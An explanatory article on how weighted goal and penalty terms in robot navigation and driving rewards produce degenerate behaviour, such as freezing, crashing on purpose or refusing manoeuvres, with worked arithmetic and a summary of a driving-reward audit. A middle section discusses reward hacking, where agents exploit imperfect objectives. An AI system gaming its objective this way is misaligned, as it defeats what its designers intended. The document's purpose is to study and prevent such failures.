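# Balancing goal and penalty terms in robot navigation objectives, and the failures that result

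## What goes into a navigation objective, and what does each term do?

A mobile robot needs a way to compare its possible movements as it navigates. Engineers usually give it an objective, a single number that its software tries to maximise. This is typically a weighted sum in which reaching the target raises the total, and things the designers want to avoid, such as danger, closeness to obstacles, wasted effort and jerky motion, lower it. Engineers who build planners often reverse the sign, call the number a cost and minimise it, which is equivalent.

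Each term in the sum is multiplied by a weight, and the weights determine how much the robot gives up on one term to do better on another. If the weights are badly chosen, the behavior with the best score can be one that nobody wanted, such as standing still in front of an open doorway, driving through a hazard to shorten the route by a few metres, or staying put while a vehicle approaches.

### The decision problem

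A navigating robot makes decisions at short, regular intervals. At each step it is in a state, which includes everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. It takes an action, often a pair of commands for forward speed and turning rate, then enters a new state and receives a reward, which may be negative. The policy is the rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time or, in most set-ups, collides with something.

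The score of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) gives the standard form as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to the last step. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) uses a γ of 0.99 to train a four-legged robot. At that value, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

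Robots turn an objective into behaviour in two main ways, reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, the robot (usually a simulated copy of it) tries actions and collects rewards, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever did better than expected. Most of this happens before deployment. A planner chooses actions while the robot is operating, using a model to predict where each possible action would lead and comparing the predictions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes a typical planner, which draws 50 candidate sequences of ten actions, scores each predicted path against the objective, carries out only the first action of the best one and then starts again. The model in that paper is learned, whereas classical planners rely on geometry and physics that engineers specified in advance. The same faulty objective may lead to different behaviour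 under the two methods, because a learner can only improve on what it has tried and a planner can only compare outcomes within its look-ahead.

### Five terms

Most navigation objectives fit one formula:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(w_g\,g_t-w_h\,h_t-w_b\,b_t-w_e\,e_t-w_s\,s_t\big)\Big]$$

Here g is the goal term, h the risk term (h for harm), b the barrier term, e the control term (e for effort), and s the smoothness term. Each w is a positive weight, and 𝔼 averages over all possible outcomes.

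| Term | Typical expression | Behaviour if it is the only term |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | metres gained towards the target in this step, plus a bonus on arrival | heads straight for the target, whatever lies between |
| Risk | estimated chance of harm × its severity | stays in, or withdraws to, the place with the lowest estimated danger |
| Barrier | exp(−x/k), where x is the distance to the nearest obstacle and k sets how near is "near" | moves to the middle of the free space and stays there |
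| Control | squared size of the command | stands still |
| Smoothness | squared change from the last command | repeats the last command, whether that means standing still or driving into a wall |

Only the goal term gives the robot an incentive to travel. A robot parked in a quiet, open spot incurs almost no penalty under the other four terms.

The goal term has several versions, which reward progress differently. *OASIS* (2026) rewards any reduction in distance at each step and penalizes any increase. Without discounting, these rewards and penalties add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a detour doesn't change the total. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which concerns a robot arm reaching past pillars, rewards approach but adds no extra penalty for retreat, so that detours don't lose too much reward. On its own,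 this version would repeatedly reward the arm for moving back and forth, but the full reward also penalizes the remaining distance at every step. Liang and colleagues reward the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than it has ever been. They acknowledge that the robot may still enter a dead end to collect the reward for nearby progress, even when its observations already suggest that the direction is wrong.

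Risk and barrier terms are easy to confuse. A barrier term depends on where things are now, while a risk term depends on a forecast. A concrete pillar 20 cm away produces a high barrier value and perhaps a low risk value. The values are reversed for a car 30 metres away and approaching fast.

The smoothness term in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) penalizes the squared change in the command, which favors gradual changes over sudden ones. A jump of 1 m/s in a single step adds a penalty of 1, but the same change spread evenly over ten steps adds ten penalties of 0.01, or 0.1 in total. Without the square, both penalties would total 1.

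Many objectives, including the one in *OASIS*, add a fixed penalty when the robot hits something and a small fixed penalty, called a step penalty, at every time step until the episode ends. Liang and colleagues include a step penalty to discourage idling and needless detours. They judge that progress, the step penalty, the collision penalty and a penalty for revisiting places affect success most, while the smoothness penalty mainly improves the robot's gait.

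### What a weight means

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, published a complete hand-written objective of this kind. Their subject is a method for learning a reward from people's judgements, and they needed a conventional reward to compare it with. For each candidate pair of speed and turning rate they simulate the path forward and compute

R = −(1/5 × goal distance + 1 × heading error + 1/8 × obstacle cost + 1 × smoothness)

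Goal distance is the straight-line distance from the end of the path to the target. Heading error is the angle between the robot's final heading and the goal orientation. The obstacle term grows exponentially near anything the robot's lidar (a laser range sensor) detects. The smoothness term is the unsquared size of the change from the previous command. Every term is a penalty, so the best possible score is zero. The team chose the weights empirically, using its dataset of recorded drives.

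Smooth commands get a weight of 1 and obstacles get 1/8, but the weights alone don't show which term matters more. Each one multiplies a quantity with its own size and units, and the paper states neither the units nor the scale of the obstacle cost.

If distance is in metres and angles are in radians, a path that ends 10 metres from the goal gets a distance penalty of 2, and a heading at a right angle to the correct one gets a penalty of 1.57. If angles are measured in degrees instead and the weights stay the same, the heading penalty becomes 90 and far outweighs the other terms.

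The obstacle cost, which has a weight of 1/8, is more worrying. If it runs from 0 to 1, it can contribute at most 0.125, and the best-scoring path would scrape along a wall to finish 63 cm nearer to the goal. If it runs from 0 to 100, the same weight lets it contribute up to 12.5, which is worth more than 60 metres of goal distance.

When a robot chooses between actions, a term matters only by how much it differs between the candidates. Being 10 metres from the goal adds roughly 2 to every candidate's penalty, so most of that 2 has no effect on the choice. A path that ends one metre closer lowers the penalty by 0.2, but an extra heading error of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raises it by the same amount. Over a short look-ahead, heading therefore influences this robot's choice more than distance does, although the distance term may be larger.

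Policies that learned from this reward did badly on a real wheeled robot. With one learning algorithm, the robot reached its goal in five of ten trials in the first setting, one of ten in the second and none in the third. With another algorithm, it never reached the goal, and in one setting it drove into the bushes. Not all of these failures can be attributed to the weights.

The second algorithm also failed in nine of ten trials in two of the three settings when it learned from the rival reward. The third setting had glass walls, which lidar fails to detect.

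Other published weights can be misleading in the same way. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), which covers route planning for ships, weights distance at 0.1 and accumulated risk at 100. If distance is in metres, one unit of risk counts as much as one kilometre of extra sailing. Whether that is cautious depends on how much danger a unit represents, so the thousandfold ratio between the weights doesn't show that safety has priority. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives progress a weight of only 0.03, against 1 for a base reward that includes a reward of 1 for arrival, a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and a penalty of 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. If progress is in metres, a ten-metre trip adds 0.3 to the reward, six times the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

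Some teams first make the terms comparable in size. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) describes coefficients chosen after preliminary training runs to balance the individual terms. This makes the weights easier to interpret, but they may still be wrong because terms of equal size don't necessarily deserve equal influence.

### Averages and bad tails

The formula averages over all possible outcomes, which can hide a rare disaster. For example, suppose that on one route, 95 runs in 100 pass without incident, four end in a scrape with a penalty of 10, and one ends in a crash with a penalty of 100, so the average penalty is 1.4. A second route has a penalty of 2 every time. The first route is better by the ordinary average, but many people would take the second.

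Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share of outcomes. For the worst 5% of runs on the first route it is (4 × 10 + 100)/5 = 28, while on the second route it is still 2, so the preference flips. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the formal definition, which it credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000). For a cost X and a worst share α,

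$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\inf_{w}\Big\{w+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The value is the smallest total, over all thresholds w, of w plus 1/α times the average overshoot beyond w. For the first route, any threshold between 0 and 10 gives this minimum, 28.

CVaR is the ordinary average when the share α is 100%, and the single worst outcome in the sample when α is small enough. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, deliberately uses an α between these extremes. *RCSP* argues that the average is too optimistic about rare dangers, and that scoring by the worst simulated future can make a robot brake, hesitate or fail to finish even when most plausible futures are safe.

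Replacing the average loss with CVaR also changes the balance of the whole objective. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) notes that CVaR is never below the average for a loss that is never negative. A designer who makes this change but keeps the old weight in effect raises the weight on risk, by a factor of twenty in the example above.

### Why a robot stops

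Stopping is sometimes the right thing to do. The leg-sensing robot gets a reward for yielding when a pedestrian crosses its path, and the largest penalty for continuing to advance on someone it could see. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) considers a damaged robot that can climb some stairs, take a mixed path, follow a long detour, or stop and ask for help. The three routes have illustrative feasibility scores of 0.41, 0.84 and 0.97. The robot should take the detour if the operator requires a score of at least 0.95, and ask for help if the operator requires 0.99. Stopping counts as a failure, usually called freezing, when a person would find an acceptable way to continue.

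Such failures have three causes. The simplest is that the weights make every journey score lower than staying put, so a better learner or a faster planner will only make the robot stop more reliably.

In other cases, a journey would score higher than stopping, but the robot still learns to stop. Freitag and colleagues describe policies that save energy by staying still and never learn the task. They explain that weighting efficiency too heavily discourages the exploration the robot needs to discover how to succeed. A reward term can also affect learning without changing the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a bonus that depends on the distance to the goal before and after each step. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to nearly the same total whichever path the robot takes, so under the standard theorem the best policy stays the same.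 But on individual steps, the robot collects a small positive bonus even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, and this bonus is larger when the robot is further from the goal. Common training algorithms respond to rewards over short stretches, so these bonuses can alter what the robot learns first.

The remaining cause, which applies to planners and controllers, is that the software finds no permitted motion. The ship planner rejects any point where its risk index exceeds 0.15. If every route crosses such a point, the planner has no path to score, and changing the weights will not produce one. A search can also run out of time or memory before it finds a path that exists. *OASIS* treats this as a distinct problem, with separate penalties for failures of the low-level optimiser and for emergency stops.

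Researchers often call bad stops "reward hacking". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and, as a result, performing poorly on the true one. "Hacking" suggests a break-in, but the robot maximised exactly the sum its designers wrote down, as writers who use the phrase acknowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that an exploit is, from the agent's side, a valid strategy like any other, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that reward hacking often means optimising the objective exactly as specified. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, go further and treat a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants.

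A more practical objection for navigation is that the phrase covers two different problems. Freitag and colleagues apply it to policies stuck at a local optimum, where the robot has failed to maximise its objective, while *AI Finds A Way* applies it to agents that have succeeded. Changing the weights may fix the second problem but not the first. "Degenerate behaviour" is a safer label for both, since it implies only that the behaviour scores well, or that learning settled on it, and that the designers would reject it.

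## When does standing still, or crashing, score better than reaching the goal?

Before training, a designer can learn a lot about a set of weights by calculating the scores for standing still and crashing.

### Three options and their scores

Take an objective with only three parts: a reward G for reaching the goal, a collision penalty C and a step penalty c. A trip takes T steps and ends in a collision with probability p. A collision ends the episode, and so does the clock, after H steps. Leave discounting aside for now. The robot can set off for the goal, wait where it is until time runs out, or deliberately drive into the nearest obstacle, which is k steps away. The expected scores are

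$$\begin{aligned}\text{going}&=(1-p)G-pC-cT\\ \text{waiting}&=-cH\\ \text{crashing}&=-C-ck\end{aligned}$$

The score for going includes all T step penalties even when a collision ends the trip early, which makes going look slightly worse than it is. The score for waiting leaves out the risk that something hits the parked robot.

Going beats both alternatives only when C lies between a floor and a ceiling:

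$$\frac{c(T-k)}{1-p}-G\;<\;C\;<\;\frac{(1-p)G+c(H-T)}{p}$$

Below the floor, crashing scores better than going. Above the ceiling, waiting does. Waiting beats crashing when C is greater than c(H − k).

Suppose G = 1, T = 50 and H = 200, with no step penalty. Waiting scores zero. A robot that crashes on 5% of its trips scores 0.95 − 0.05C on average by heading for the goal. This is negative when C exceeds 19, so the best-scoring behaviour is then to stay parked.

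With C fixed at 5, going scores 1 − 6p, so waiting scores better whenever p is above 1/6. A policy early in training may crash on most of its trips, and it would then score better by staying still. A better-trained policy that crashes on one trip in twenty scores 0.7 by going. The same collision penalty can therefore favour waiting early in training but not later.

A step penalty raises the ceiling on C because it lowers the score for waiting. With c = 0.01, waiting until the episode times out scores −2, so the robot that crashes on 5% of its trips should go unless C exceeds 49. But a collision ends the episode, so it also stops the step penalties. Suppose a robot that is still learning crashes on 95% of its trips, with C = 1 and an obstacle ten steps away. Driving straight into the obstacle scores −1.1, trying to reach the goal scores −1.4, and waiting scores −2.

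Raising C above 1.9 makes waiting the best option instead of crashing on purpose. For this beginner, the floor on C is 7, which is above the ceiling of about 1.6, so no collision penalty makes the trip worthwhile. With the other values unchanged, the floor and ceiling meet when p reaches about 0.86.

The table gives the best-scoring option for three levels of skill and three collision penalties, all with c = 0.01 and k = 10.

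| Chance of collision per trip | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | crash | wait | wait |
| 50% | go | wait | wait |
| 5% | go | go | wait |

The time limit matters too, although it isn't a weight. Doubling H to 400 steps raises the ceiling for the 5% robot from 49 to 89. Shortening episodes to save computing time also reduces the total penalty for standing still.

### The obstacle as a cheap exit

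The same problem arises in control theory, with no learning involved. *Optimal Navigation Functions for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Horowitz and Burdick, 2014) computes a navigation function, which assigns a value to every position so that a robot that always moves toward lower values reaches its goal. The value is derived from the expected remaining cost, which can include time, control effort, and a final cost that depends on where the run ends. A run ends when the robot reaches the edge of the free space, and that edge includes the obstacles as well as the goal.

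Hitting an obstacle is therefore another way to end the run, with its own penalty. Horowitz and Burdick remark that if this penalty is lower than the cost of crossing the space and entering the goal, colliding has the lowest total cost. Their runs have no time limit, so waiting forever is never attractive when time has a cost, and only the lower bound on C matters. The one version of their method that guarantees no collisions has no cost for time or location. This agrees with the inequalities above, where setting c to zero makes crashing score worse than going to the goal, for any positive C.

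They suggest raising the obstacle penalty until it is high enough, but write that calculating the value in advance "remains an open question". The floor formula does not settle this question because it treats T and p as known. In a real building, T depends on where the robot starts, and p depends on the route the optimisation selects. The penalty also has to be high enough for the worst starting point.

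### An audit of published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such mistakes also occur outside toy examples. The team collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Thirteen were all the papers on the subject that they had found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues by the time the survey began, and six came from respected venues more focused on autonomous driving. The team arbitrarily picked ten for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

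The central test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays motionless where someone last parked it. Knox and colleagues assume that any reasonable group of people would choose the parked car over a certain collision. They added up the rewards for both drives without discounting, for nine of the ten papers. (In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.)

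Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. The team didn't calculate scores for the other nine papers in the survey, but after reading their reward functions, it thought the proportion was probably similar.

The scores below for the seven are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths where the papers didn't give them.

| Main source of reward | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete trip |
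|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres travelled | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed, on a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Speed, within a limit | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Speed above 40 km/h, and overtaking | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Matching a target speed and keeping clear of other cars | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Matching a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Speed, in a racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

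Unlike the simple formula, most of these objectives reward speed or distance throughout the trip, and the car keeps the reward it collected before a crash. If a full trip collects D of this reward, a crash halfway scores about D/2 − C. With no step penalty, staying parked then scores higher than crashing halfway only if C exceeds D/2.

The reward based on metres comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives one point per metre and subtracts collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002. Wrecking the car completely therefore lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Leaving the lane in the crash adds a penalty of 2, but on a one-kilometre route the collision penalty would still have to exceed 501 for the parked car to score higher. In the overtaking reward, a car at top speed makes up for the collision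 penalty in about a third of a second, if the simulator runs at 30 steps per second, as the audit assumes.

The comparison is not very sensitive to the assumed route lengths. Under the overtaking reward, crashing scores better than staying parked on any route longer than about 15 metres.

If a car earns credit for the share of the route it covers, one that always stops exactly halfway earns the same average credit as one that completes half of its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues, who make this comparison, would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway.

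In the fifth row of the table, the high penalty for waiting also matters. The parked car loses about 6,000 points for failing to match its target speed over the six-minute time limit, and recovers 2,700 for keeping its distance from other vehicles.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that may hit a stationary obstacle blocking its road because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the collision penalty. The review credits this example to the audit, although the audit's test used a parked car and an open road. The arithmetic is still right for the roundabout reward, which has a step penalty of 0.1 every tenth of a second and a collision penalty of 10. After 11 seconds behind a broken-down lorry, the car has lost more than it would have by hitting the lorry at once.

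Under all seven rewards, a car that can reach the goal safely should still do so. In every row, a complete trip scores at least twice as much as a crash halfway. Under the CARLA reward, the crash scores 502 points less than the complete trip, and 500 of those points are for metres the car didn't drive. The flaw appears when the car can't drive safely, because staying parked then scores no better than driving and crashing.

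Knox and colleagues left out discounting because they were testing how well the objective describes the task, but nearly all the papers used it in training. The table therefore shows what the objectives reward over a whole trip, which may differ from the behavior a particular algorithm would learn.

### How much risk the weights allow

Two of the nine reward functions passed the parked-car test. To examine them more closely, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the collision rate at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score. In the notation used here, the break-even chance of a collision is

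$$p^{*}=\frac{\text{complete trip}-\text{stay parked}}{\text{complete trip}-\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, is almost exactly the simple objective above, with a goal reward of 1, a collision penalty of 10 and a step penalty of 0.01. The audit assumes a 20-step crossing and a limit of 100 steps. A complete trip then scores 0.8, staying parked scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. On average, setting off scores better than staying parked if the chance of a crash is below 1.8/10.9, or about 16.5%, which is about one crossing in six. Discounting every step by 0.99 lowers this threshold to about 13%.

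The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. The penalty is at least 500 even at very low speed, while waiting out the two-minute limit gives a penalty of 120, so the car can't gain by bumping gently into something to end the episode. Standing still scores better than driving to the goal if the chance of a collision is above about 3.8% per trip.

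To compare these figures with human driving, the team converted them to distance per collision. If a car completes (1 − p\*)/p\* trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway, the distance is

$$\Big(\frac{1-p^{*}}{p^{*}}+0.5\Big)\times\text{trip length}$$

This comes to 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward, with a crossing of about 20 metres, and 1.02 km per collision for LeTS-Drive, with trips of 40 metres. The seven rewards that failed the parked-car test have no such break-even point, because even a car that is certain to crash halfway scores higher than one that stays parked.

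The human figures are police-reported collisions per kilometre for American drivers of different ages. Knox and colleagues also estimated a rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37, a published estimate of the added risk at or above a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, driving would score better than not driving for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

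The comparison is rough, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary motorists spend much of their time on uneventful roads, while these simulated cars are always at intersections or among pedestrians, so a rate per kilometre exaggerates the gap. Many minor bumps are also never reported to police. And the racing game shouldn't count, because nobody gets hurt in it. But these corrections would have to explain a 2,000-fold gap in the best case, and one crash in every six or seven crossings is unacceptable regardless of the distance driven.

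### Would a stricter penalty stop the car from learning?

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the collision penalty that matches a chosen level of risk. The drunk teenager has roughly one collision per 2,000 km, or one per 100,000 of the 20-metre crossings. For the intersection reward to break even at that rate, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000, but the published value is 10.

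A team might hesitate to use such a large penalty because a new policy that crashes on every tenth crossing would score about −18,000 by driving and −1 by waiting. Knox and colleagues themselves warn that, with a severe enough penalty, a learning algorithm may get stuck at not moving because its current policy is too dangerous to drive with.

They reply that designers can get learning started in other ways, such as training from a policy that already drives reasonably well or adding temporary rewards to guide it. They also point out that a lenient penalty is an unreliable fix. The penalty needed to discourage collisions without halting the car depends on how well the car currently drives, so the suitable value keeps rising as the policy improves. But the objective is supposed to describe the task, and the harm done by a collision doesn't depend on the driver's skill.

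One proposal is to set the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, start training with a much smaller penalty, and gradually raise it to the true value. By the end of training, the policy is trained on the intended objective.

In principle this answers the objection, but the audit didn't test it and lists an experimental demonstration as future work. The schedule could also fail in practice if the penalty rises faster than the policy improves and exceeds the ceiling partway through.

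### Where such weights come from

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

This process is likely to produce low collision penalties. A team whose car does not move will probably lower the penalty, but once the car drives, nothing similar prompts the team to raise it again. Knox and colleagues note that collision penalties were low partly to help the policies explore. They also warn that weights tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and test scenes the team used.

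A financial objective would give every outcome a price, so its terms would share a unit and need no weights. To price a death, it could use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving objective that priced outcomes this way.

The parked-car test is one of eight checks, and the rewards did badly on others too. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded or penalised a style of driving as well as its results, for instance by penalising lane changes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. In the journal version of the audit, Knox and colleagues (2023) add that the ten rewards they studied closely all left out at least one thing that matters in driving, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

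Several members of the team later studied how people design rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then recruited 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field and gave them an hour to train an agent on a small grid. The agent has to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners.

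Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant's reward gave the agent 0.3 points for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Another participant's reward gave 0.5 points for the same state. It worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the agent scored higher by staying hungry. The longer trip made reaching the food less worthwhile than staying put, as a larger T does in the inequalities above.

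Booth and colleagues trace these mistakes mainly to the way people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. The grid is far simpler than a road, but a designer who considers one moment at a time makes a similar mistake when 0.3 points per step seems harmless and a collision penalty of 10 seems severe, because the algorithm adds up rewards over hundreds of steps.

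I found no study that repeats the driving audit on newer rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed a later set of driving papers and found that most add their reward terms together, but they didn't rerun the audit's tests. The only validation method they found was the audit's manual one, and they doubt that anyone can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. The parked-car comparison can still be done by hand, since it needs only two sums.

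The closest recent count is for robot hands rather than navigation. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines rewards that two automated design methods, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 manipulation tasks. It found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, while 10.4% and 4.7% let the robot score highly while failing the task. The paper presents a rival method, so its authors had an interest in finding faults, and none of these figures measures how many of the rewards would favour a crash over standing still.

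## Why do learned policies settle on standing still?

A robot can learn to stand still even when travelling to the goal would score far higher, because the learning algorithm estimates scores from its own attempts, and most early attempts go badly.

### How a policy stops exploring

Continuous mountain car, a standard test problem, shows the process with just one penalty. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. In the version that *GEP-PG* (2018) describes, reaching the top earns 100 points, and every step subtracts 0.1 × a², where a is the force the car applies, between −1 and 1. Applying full force for 100 steps loses 10 points, so a successful run of that length scores 90, while a car that never moves scores zero.

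At first the car applies random forces, which mostly cancel out. If no attempt reaches the top, the scores differ only by how much force each attempt used, and the gentlest attempt scores best. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards gentler actions, which makes the next attempts less likely to succeed.

The penalty also discourages exploration directly. Many algorithms explore by adding random variation to the action the policy prefers. If the preferred force is m and the variation has standard deviation s, the average penalty per step is

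$$0.1\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]=0.1\,(m^2+s^2)$$

Until the car finds the goal, it can improve its score by lowering the mean command m, so that it pushes less, or the standard deviation s, so that it experiments less. Algorithms that adjust both can produce a car that neither moves nor experiments. Smoothness terms penalise experimenting even more, because the average squared change between consecutive commands is 2s² if each varies independently of the last.

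An occasional success may not be enough to reverse this. If one early attempt in 50 reaches the top and every attempt loses 10 points for effort, the average score is 2 − 10 = −8, still worse than doing nothing. *GEP-PG* calls the reward "deceptive" until the car first reaches the goal, and says learning succeeds only if this happens soon enough for the goal reward to outweigh the tendency to stop accelerating.

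The size of the penalty determines whether standing still is a learning failure or the highest-scoring policy. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) uses the same problem with a penalty of a², ten times as large, and also describes staying in the valley as a suboptimal solution. But with this penalty, 100 steps at full force use up the entire goal reward, so a car that needed more than 100 such steps to reach the goal would score higher by staying still.

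### Small weights on effort

*Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) aimed to make the footsteps of aibo, a robot dog, quieter. The first attempts either failed to converge or taught aibo to stand still, which avoids footstep noise entirely. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a similar problem when robots are rewarded for smooth actions and low angular velocity, since a motionless robot scores perfectly on both.

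One response is to keep the penalties for movement very small. Kimoto, Yamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments*, trained a simulated swimming robot with seven moving joints. The training objective multiplies forward speed by 10, squared joint velocity by −0.002 and the work done by the motors by −0.005. The team kept the two penalty weights small so that the penalties wouldn't dominate early in training, when the robot is slow, and cause it to stay still.

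If speeds are in metres and radians per second, turning all seven joints at 1 radian per second incurs a penalty of 0.014 points per step. Swimming forward at 1.4 millimetres per second gains the same number of points, so even clumsy wriggling can make up for its penalty. Kimoto and colleagues say they chose the weights for this reason, but they don't report a run with larger ones, so their paper doesn't show how large the weights would have to be for the robot to stop moving.

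The same objective has a penalty of 10,000 for exceeding a speed limit, which the team set to catch abnormal behaviour in the simulator. The robot still learned to swim. Early in training, a huge penalty that the robot rarely triggers may discourage movement less than a small one that it incurs at every step.

*Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) compared penalty weights for a four-legged robot that starts with natural-looking walking motions and learns corrections for difficult terrain. The team trained six policies, penalizing the size of the corrections with weights from 0 to 100. Weights below 0.001 gave a high success rate but irregular gaits. Weights above 10 made the robot worse at high steps and steep slopes, so a penalty that keeps motion smooth may already be too high even when a robot still moves.

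### Cars that would not attempt the turn

Collision penalties can have the same effect as effort penalties. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration. Other drivers might yield, ignore the car or speed up as it approached, and the policy couldn't predict which.

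For the left turn, a collision scored −50, failing to complete the manoeuvre scored 0, and completing it scored

$$50\,e^{-\text{steps}/50}+10$$

Each step lasts a tenth of a second. A turn that takes 100 steps, or 10 seconds, therefore scores about 16.8.

The team first tried to make the car safer by increasing the collision penalty, for example to 1,000. The resulting policies were too conservative and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre at all. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened, but the arithmetic shows how much the larger penalty changed. A 100-step turn has a positive average score only if the chance of a collision is below

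$$\frac{16.8}{16.8+50}\approx25\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{16.8}{16.8+1000}\approx1.6\%$$

The larger penalty did address a real problem, since the original one was too small to discourage risky turns. A rushed turn that takes 50 steps scores 28.4, so under the original penalty the car should rush unless that raises its chance of crashing by more than about 15 percentage points. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 1.1 percentage points. But it also means that a car still learning to turn scores higher on average by not turning if it crashes on more than one turn in 60.

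The team's later results suggest that some policy would have scored better than refusing to turn under the larger penalty, but training with that penalty often didn't find it. Their most cautious car completed all 700 test turns across seven traffic settings without a collision. Even a turn that took the full 30 seconds would score about 10, and would be worth attempting if the car crashed on fewer than one turn in 100.

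### Choosing the level of caution after training

Tang and colleagues kept the penalty at 50 and changed how the car treats uncertainty. Their network estimates the average future score of an action and how widely that score might vary. It then ranks actions by their CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn α, which the policy receives as an extra input. One policy can therefore learn many levels of caution, and an operator can choose among them after training.

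The estimate assumes that future scores follow a normal distribution. The paper's formula subtracts φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations from the average, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The usual formula subtracts φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α standard deviations. When α is 0.02, the usual formula gives 2.4 standard deviations and the paper's gives about 0.8. If the software used the paper's formula, a smaller α still means more caution, but the α values don't correspond to true percentages of the worst outcomes.

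With α at 0.3 or below, the car completed every left turn in testing without a collision, including in faster and denser traffic than it had trained on. DDPG, the ordinary learning algorithm the team built its method on, had no collisions in the original traffic but crashed on up to 20% of turns in the new conditions.

The results for merging are less encouraging. The table shows percentages of 100 trials in the training traffic and the range across six settings with faster or denser traffic.

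| Policy | Training traffic: collisions | Training traffic: completed | New traffic: collisions | New traffic: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 0–1 | 1–7 |
| α = 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 0–1 | 5–11 |
| α = 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 0–1 | 43–57 |
| α = 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 0–2 | 70–94 |
| α = 1.0 | 8 | 92 | 8–18 | 76–92 |
| DDPG | 0 | 100 | 1–5 | 95–99 |

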